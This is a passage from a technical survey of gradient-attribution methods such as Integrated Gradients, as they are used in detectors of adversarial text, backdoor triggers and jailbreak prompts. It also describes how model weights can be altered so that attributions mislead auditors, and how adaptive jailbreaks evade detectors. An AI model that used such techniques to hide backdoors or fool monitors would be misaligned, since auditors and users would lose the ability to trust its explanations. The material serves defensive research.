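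This protection depends on using enough points. With 10 points ending at the input, the sum attributes about −1.74 to x₂, which is larger in magnitude than the 1 attributed to x₁. The completeness check catches this error because the attributions add up to −0.74 instead of 1.008. Wang and colleagues also used 10 points, though they report that other numbers made little difference.

More integration points don't help if the alteration changes the true integral. The earlier two-pixel network, x₁ + 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂, gives the same output as plain x₁ on every black-and-white image, yet IG moves all the credit from x₁ to x₂ while still satisfying completeness exactly. The network that Matuszek and colleagues built to attack IG works the same way, behaving differently only on inputs that no user would supply.

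A developer who controls the weights may therefore be able to influence the explanation without changing the decisions, so a small attribution to gender is not enough to show an auditor that a model ignores gender. It is stronger evidence when the auditor has reason to trust whoever trained the model.

The available defences are partial. Wang and colleagues say that inspecting the weights is unlikely to reveal the alteration. Fine-tuning the model, or training a copy to imitate it, might remove the misleading gradients. But if the attributions then change, the auditor can't tell whether the original was deceptive or the new training changed how the model works.

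Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect them, although other researchers have fooled both in other ways. Whether one model could fool every kind of method at once was an open question in 2020. An auditor can also test the suspected feature directly, without using gradients, for instance by changing the pronouns in a set of biographies and counting how many predictions change.

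## Perturbing influential text embeddings in detection

Some security systems score the words of each incoming text, disturb the highest-scoring ones and measure how the model reacts. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on the text x and record a score F, such as the probability of the predicted class.
2. Attribute F to the token embeddings and combine each token's coordinates into one importance score.
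3. Select the k tokens with the highest scores, or the most influential coordinates within them.
4. Perturb the selected embeddings by masking them, shrinking them or adding noise.
5. Run the model on the perturbed text x̃ and measure the change.
6. Flag the text if the change is larger than a threshold τ.

In the simplest version, the detector flags a text when perturbing it changes the model's output by more than a threshold, |F(x) − F(x̃)| > τ. Other versions measure how far the embedding of the whole text moves, or whether a chatbot starts to refuse. Some replace the threshold with a trained classifier. Others don't flag texts and instead use the model's answer to the perturbed text.

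IG is only one way to do step 2, and most published systems use the plain gradient, LRP or attention instead, so their results are not direct evidence about IG. The ranking should also suit the perturbation, since the deletion effect predicts the result of masking one token and the gradient predicts the result of adding a little noise.

Setting the threshold is difficult because the model's output on ordinary texts also depends on a few words. In the toy review classifier, masking "great" lowers the output by 0.453, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag an honest review. One solution is to run the procedure on many ordinary texts and choose τ so that only a small share, such as 1%, exceeds it. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) describes this approach for detectors of jailbreak prompts, which get a chatbot to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

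### Why tampered texts may react differently

An adversarial text has had a few words or letters changed to make a classifier mislabel it, while its meaning stays much the same to a reader. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start from the theory that such texts lie close to a decision boundary, in regions where it curves sharply, so a small further change can have a large effect.

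A text with a backdoor trigger may be far from any decision boundary, because the trigger can push the probability of the attacker's label close to 1. But the trigger supplies most of the evidence for that label, so masking it makes the prediction depend on the other words.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* that successful jailbreak prompts are rare and surrounded by similar prompts that the model refuses. A small perturbation should therefore bring the refusal back, while a harmless prompt has no refusal nearby.

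Chen shows this difference for Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot, by adding random noise to the embeddings of 100 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreak prompts. The model kept answering the harmless prompts at nearly every noise level. Without noise, it also answered most of the jailbreak prompts, but that share fell quickly as the noise grew. The jailbreak prompts all came from one attack. Chen also added noise to every token, so the experiment supports the idea that jailbreak prompts are fragile, but not that a few influential tokens make them so.

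### What IG has contributed to detectors

Researchers can use IG to inspect a detector without perturbing the inputs IG selects. *Token Prediction as Implicit Classification to Identify LLM-Generated Text* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced T5-Sentinel, which classifies a text as written by a person or by one of four language models. It separated human from machine text with 95.6% accuracy. Removing all punctuation lowered its AUC by about 0.3, which raised the question of whether it had learned only punctuation habits.

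Chen and colleagues ran IG with 100 steps and a baseline of padding tokens. They found large attributions on clauses and repeated verbs, and concluded that punctuation matters to the detector because it marks the structure of the text. This conclusion rests on example texts, and a detector can use verbs and still depend heavily on commas. In a separate, more direct test, they removed one punctuation mark at a time, and only removing full stops or commas made a significant difference.

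*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to using IG in the detection procedure itself. It scores each word of a sentence with four methods: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, LRP and IG with a zero baseline. For each method, a small LSTM takes the absolute scores in word order and predicts whether the sentence is adversarial. A final layer combines the four predictions.

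If TextShield flags a sentence as adversarial, it replaces words that have high plain-gradient scores with their most common synonyms and runs the classifier again. IG therefore affects whether TextShield perturbs a sentence, but not which words it changes.

TextShield's formula for IG also differs from the usual one because it moves one word's embedding from zero to its actual value while keeping the other words fixed. If TextShield averages each word's coordinate scores, as the paper describes for the plain gradient, its IG scores rank words by the size of their deletion effects, much as Sequential IG does.

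Shen and colleagues tested the detector on BERT classifiers with three datasets and four attacks, each time leaving the tested attack out of the training data. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of adversarial sentences caught with the share of flags that are correct, ranged from 89.9% to 97.5% and was higher than the scores of two earlier detectors in all twelve cases. Its F1 score was lower on other kinds of tampering, at about 85% for changed characters and 77% to 81% for rewritten sentences.

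Shen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy on adversarial sentences fell when they removed one scoring method at a time. Averaged over the four attacks, it fell by about 7.5 percentage points without the plain gradient, 4.8 without guided backpropagation, 4.7 without IG and 4.6 without LRP. They rank LRP second, IG third and guided backpropagation last, but these averages are too close to support any order among the three.

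### Masking the most important words

Tuck and Verma's detector, GPS, measures how much the embedding of a whole text moves when one word disappears. It computes this embedding, e, by averaging the model's final-layer vectors for all the tokens. It then ranks the words, masks the top 20 one at a time and computes for each

sensitivity = 1 − cosine similarity(e, e with the word masked)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, so a sensitivity of 0 means that masking the word did not change the embedding's direction. In one example, replacing "awful" with "terrible" in "The film was severely awful" fooled the classifier. The sensitivity was 0.014 for "awful" and 0.028 for "terrible".

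GPS classifies a text with a small recurrent network rather than a threshold. The network processes each word's sensitivity and importance score in order. Tuck and Verma trained it on labelled examples and tested it on 18 combinations of three datasets, three attacks and two language models. Half of the test texts were adversarial.

They compared four ways of ranking the words: the size of the plain gradient, attention, Grad-SAM (which multiplies attention weights by their gradients) and random choice. IG was not among them. The table gives accuracy for each attack, averaged over the six combinations of dataset and model. The last row shows results for an existing detector that measures how sharply the model's loss rises around the text.

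| Method | BERT-Attack (words) | TextFooler (words) | DeepWordBug (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, random choice | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPS, attention | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| GPS, Grad-SAM | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPS, plain gradient | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness detector | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Accuracy with the gradient ranking averaged 88.5% and ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%. Tuck and Verma describe GPS as more than 85% accurate, which is true of 13 of the 18 combinations. The other five all involve BERT-Attack.

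Why the gradient ranking helps is less clear. Masking random words produced 1.88 times as much movement in adversarial texts as in ordinary ones, close to the ratio of 1.93 for words chosen by gradient. The whole adversarial text therefore seems unstable, not just the changed words. With the gradient ranking, the classifier also receives the gradient scores, while in the random version it receives only ones and zeros. Some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from masking better words.

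GPS performs almost as well when it masks fewer words. On BERT-Attack texts, its F1 score with five masked words was over 98% of its F1 score with 50.

GPS detected character-level changes more accurately than word-level ones. For character-level changes, however, ranking the altered words nearer the top did not improve detection. The correlation between ranking quality and detection accuracy was −0.10, compared with 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler. On the long IMDB film reviews, random masking detected about 93% of the character-level cases correctly, so a better ranking could add little.

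GPS also generalized poorly from character-level changes to subtler word changes. A detector trained on DeepWordBug had an F1 score of 0.94 on that attack but 0.65 on BERT-Attack. Detectors transferred well in the other direction and between datasets.

Other detectors use the same idea with different measurements. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) masks words, fills the gaps with a language model and measures how much the text's representation changes. An earlier version masked every word in turn, but this one uses the plain gradient to select only the important words.

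*RTD-Guard* (2026) does not use gradients. A second, ready-made model estimates the probability that each token has replaced another word. The detector masks the tokens with the highest probabilities and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes by more than a threshold. Unlike an attribution, this ranking does not measure how much the classifier used each word.

### Removing backdoor triggers

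Two backdoor defences try to restore the correct prediction instead of flagging the input. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents the first, AttDef. A separate language model checks each text for words that look out of place, and texts that pass go straight to the classifier. In the rest, AttDef scores the tokens with a partial form of LRP, masks every token whose score exceeds a threshold, and runs the classifier again.

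If defenders have the poisoned training data, AttDef also uses it to build a list of likely triggers in advance. In that setting, the defence lowered the average attack success rate from about 99% to 19% and reduced accuracy on clean texts by 2.9 percentage points. The list contained 65% of the true triggers, but only 16% of its entries were triggers.

Without the training data, attack success fell by an average of 48 percentage points, so roughly half the attacks still worked. The table compares this version's reductions in attack success, in percentage points, with those of ONION, which deletes words if the text becomes more fluent without them.

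| Dataset | ONION | AttDef |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 44.9 | 50.7 |
| OLID (tweets) | 63.5 | 24.4 |
| AG News | 68.9 | 66.9 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.1 | 51.3 |

AttDef's higher average comes from the long reviews, where deleting one word barely changes the text's fluency. It did much worse on tweets. Li and colleagues suspected that the attribution was split among several triggers in one tweet, so none reached the threshold. When they inserted one trigger instead of three, the reduction rose from 24 to 61 points, though ONION still did better at 69.

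IG could have the same problem, since it also divides credit among redundant features. Selecting a fixed number of top-ranked tokens would avoid the need for a threshold, but would require choosing that number.

The defence in *IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes this second approach. It ranks tokens by the size of the plain gradient or by attention, then deletes the top few. When the number of selected tokens matched the number of triggers, the gradient ranking found 98.5% of nonsense-word triggers on SST-2, while the attention ranking found 56.7%. For whole-sentence triggers, the gradient ranking found 73.1%.

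A real defender doesn't know how many triggers there are, if any. The table shows the results on SST-2 with nonsense-word triggers.

| Rule | Attack success | Accuracy on clean texts |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 92.4% |
| Delete the top three tokens | 36.7% | 75.8% |
| Delete them only if their gradients are small | 60.4% | 91.4% |
| Delete exactly as many tokens as there are triggers | 12.2% | 92.4% |

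Deleting three tokens from every text ruins many predictions on clean texts. In "a sometimes tedious film", for example, it removes "tedious", the word that reveals the sentiment.

The third rule spares the tokens with the largest gradients, which works because of saturation. A trigger makes the classifier so confident that the gradient of its loss is close to zero for every token, whereas important words in a clean text usually have much larger gradients. IMBERT therefore uses the relative sizes of the gradients to find the trigger and their absolute size to decide whether the text is suspicious. Here, saturation shrank the gradients without changing their order, as in the earlier logistic example.

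The same rule reduced attack success to 18.9% for sentence triggers on SST-2, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It failed against triggers that consist of a grammatical structure, where attack success fell only from 95.5% to 94.1%. Such triggers don't depend on a small set of words, so ranking tokens does little to locate them.

### Disturbing jailbreak prompts

Token Highlighter, a 2025 method that Chen describes, shrinks the embeddings of influential tokens in a prompt. It computes the probability that the chatbot will begin its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement, then takes the gradient of the negative log of that probability with respect to each token's embedding. It multiplies the embeddings with the largest gradients by a number between 0 and 1. The chatbot then answers the altered prompt, so the method weakens a jailbreak instead of flagging it.

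The importance score is the size of the plain gradient, although the gradient times the embedding would be better suited to shrinking embeddings. A token with a large gradient at right angles to its embedding would rank at the top, even though shrinking that embedding slightly would have almost no effect.

In Chen's comparison of defenses against six attacks on Vicuna-7B, Token Highlighter greatly reduced attack success while keeping ordinary answers close in quality to the undefended model's. Gradient Cuff, a detector based on random noise, achieved a similar balance but took longer because it runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt. Another method blocked more attacks but cut the quality score by more than half.

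Lin and colleagues provide evidence that a detector doesn't need to find influential words. Theirs adds noise to a prompt's embeddings and flags the prompt if the chatbot then refuses it. It tries different amounts of noise, up to a fixed number of attempts.

They compared four choices of token to perturb: the last token of the prompt, random tokens, the three most harmful words, and the key words of a fictional story in the prompt. A language model picked out the harmful words and the fictional ones. Perturbing the last token worked best. The fictional words did slightly better than the harmful ones, which did about as well as random tokens. The final system uses the last token and random tokens.

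No single coordinate was more effective to perturb than the others, and perturbing 5, 10 or 20 of them worked no better than perturbing one.

These results count against the assumption that a jailbreak depends on a few recognisably harmful words. They don't test attribution, because a language model chose the harmful words by their meaning. IG might have selected the last token, or another token that looks harmless. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last token works because it summarises the whole prompt. But at the embedding layer, its vector represents only that token, and later layers add information from the rest of the prompt.

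As the noise got stronger, refusals alternated with normal answers, and very strong noise produced gibberish. A gradient at the original prompt can't predict this pattern, and an IG attribution doesn't describe it, because IG measures a path to the baseline.

The table gives the share of successful jailbreak prompts that the detector caught, and the share of harmless prompts it flagged by mistake.

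| Model | Four attacks | AutoDAN-Turbo | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.65 | 0 to 0.01 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.52 | 0 |

AutoDAN-Turbo was the strongest attack tested. When Lin and colleagues searched exhaustively in exploratory tests, they always found noise that restored the refusal, so the lower rates here may partly reflect the limited number of attempts. Some of the perfect scores for LLaMA2 may be based on very few prompts, because two of the four attacks succeeded only 3% and 0% of the time on the undefended model.

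### False alarms and adaptive opponents

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, and a detector catches 68% of jailbreaks while flagging 2% of harmless prompts, the worst figures for LLaMA2 in the table. Out of a million prompts, it would correctly flag 680 and wrongly flag 19,980, so about 97% of its flags would be mistakes. Accuracy figures such as those for GPS don't show this problem, because half of the test texts were adversarial.

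Lin and colleagues took the harmless prompts in their test from two general collections of instructions. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine is also legitimate, but it is closer to what a chatbot would refuse, so a little noise might cause a refusal. A test of false alarms should include such borderline requests.

GuardReasoner, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe prompts, caught 65% to 76% of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts, at least as many as the noise method on every model. But it also flagged 38% of the harmless prompts in one collection and 24% in the other.

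When Lin and colleagues let AutoDAN-Turbo adapt to their detector, the attack's success rate rose from 26% to 33% on Vicuna, from 10% to 17% on LLaMA2 and from 29% to 30% on Qwen. The detector still helped, since the rates without it were 75%, 31% and 60%, but later attacks might adapt better.

Backdoor defences face a more direct problem, because the attacker has influenced the model that supplies the gradients. An attacker might manipulate those gradients, as Wang and colleagues did with their merged classifier, to hide a trigger from IMBERT. That manipulation still affected IG, but less than it affected gradient times input, which is a reason to use IG here.

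In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a detector of machine-written text harder to fool by adding training examples in which important embeddings are perturbed. They select these embeddings using a network trained to predict the sizes of plain gradients.

### Cost, access and the choice of ranking

The systems differ in what they need to know about the model and in how much computation they add.

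| System | Importance score | Access needed | Main work per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextShield | Plain gradient, guided backpropagation, LRP and IG | Weights | Four sets of scores, then a rerun if flagged |
| GPS with 20 words | Plain gradient in its best version | Weights | One gradient and 20 masked runs |
| AttDef | Partial LRP | Weights | One backward pass and a rerun, plus a second model |
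| IMBERT | Plain gradient or attention | Weights | One gradient and a rerun |
| Token Highlighter | Plain gradient | Weights | One gradient before answering |
| Lin and colleagues | None | Token embeddings | Repeated answers until one is a refusal |
| *RTD-Guard* | Probability of replacement, from a second model | Output probabilities | Two runs, plus a second model |

Users of commercial chatbots usually can't obtain the weights, so Tuck and Verma suggest computing the gradients on a substitute model. Lin and colleagues tested a similar workaround for their own method. They found effective noise on an open model, converted the disturbed embeddings to the nearest words, and sent the altered prompts to closed models. This detected 56% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts on GPT-4.1 and 76% on Gemini 2.5. With one altered prompt per text instead of many, the rates were 18% and 22%. However, trying many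 versions also gives a harmless prompt more chances to be refused.

Searching for noise takes the most computation on harmless prompts. For a jailbreak, the search stops at the first refusal, after an average of 3 to 18 attempts depending on the model. For a harmless prompt, the detector makes every allowed attempt before accepting it. Since most prompts are harmless, the total computation depends mainly on the attempt limit, which had to be about 50 for the detector to reach a 90% detection rate.

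Shen and colleagues report that TextShield's detector adds about 60 milliseconds to a BERT prediction that takes 20 to 30 milliseconds. That seems too fast for IG with the usual 20 to 300 points, so they may have used very few.

If GPS used 100-point IG instead of the plain gradient, it would compute 100 gradients rather than 1 and still need the 20 masked runs. For a 40-word text, masking each word in turn would take only 40 runs, without having to rank the words first.

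The published results give little reason to spend the extra computation on IG by default. The plain gradient found nearly all of the nonsense-word triggers in IMBERT's test on SST-2, and it contributed more than IG to TextShield. But neither study swapped the plain gradient for IG while keeping the rest of the detector fixed, and Li and colleagues leave the comparison of attribution methods for AttDef to future work.

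IG is most likely to help when several triggers are present and any one of them is enough on its own, because it still gives credit to redundant features. A defender would then need to mask the top-ranked tokens together.
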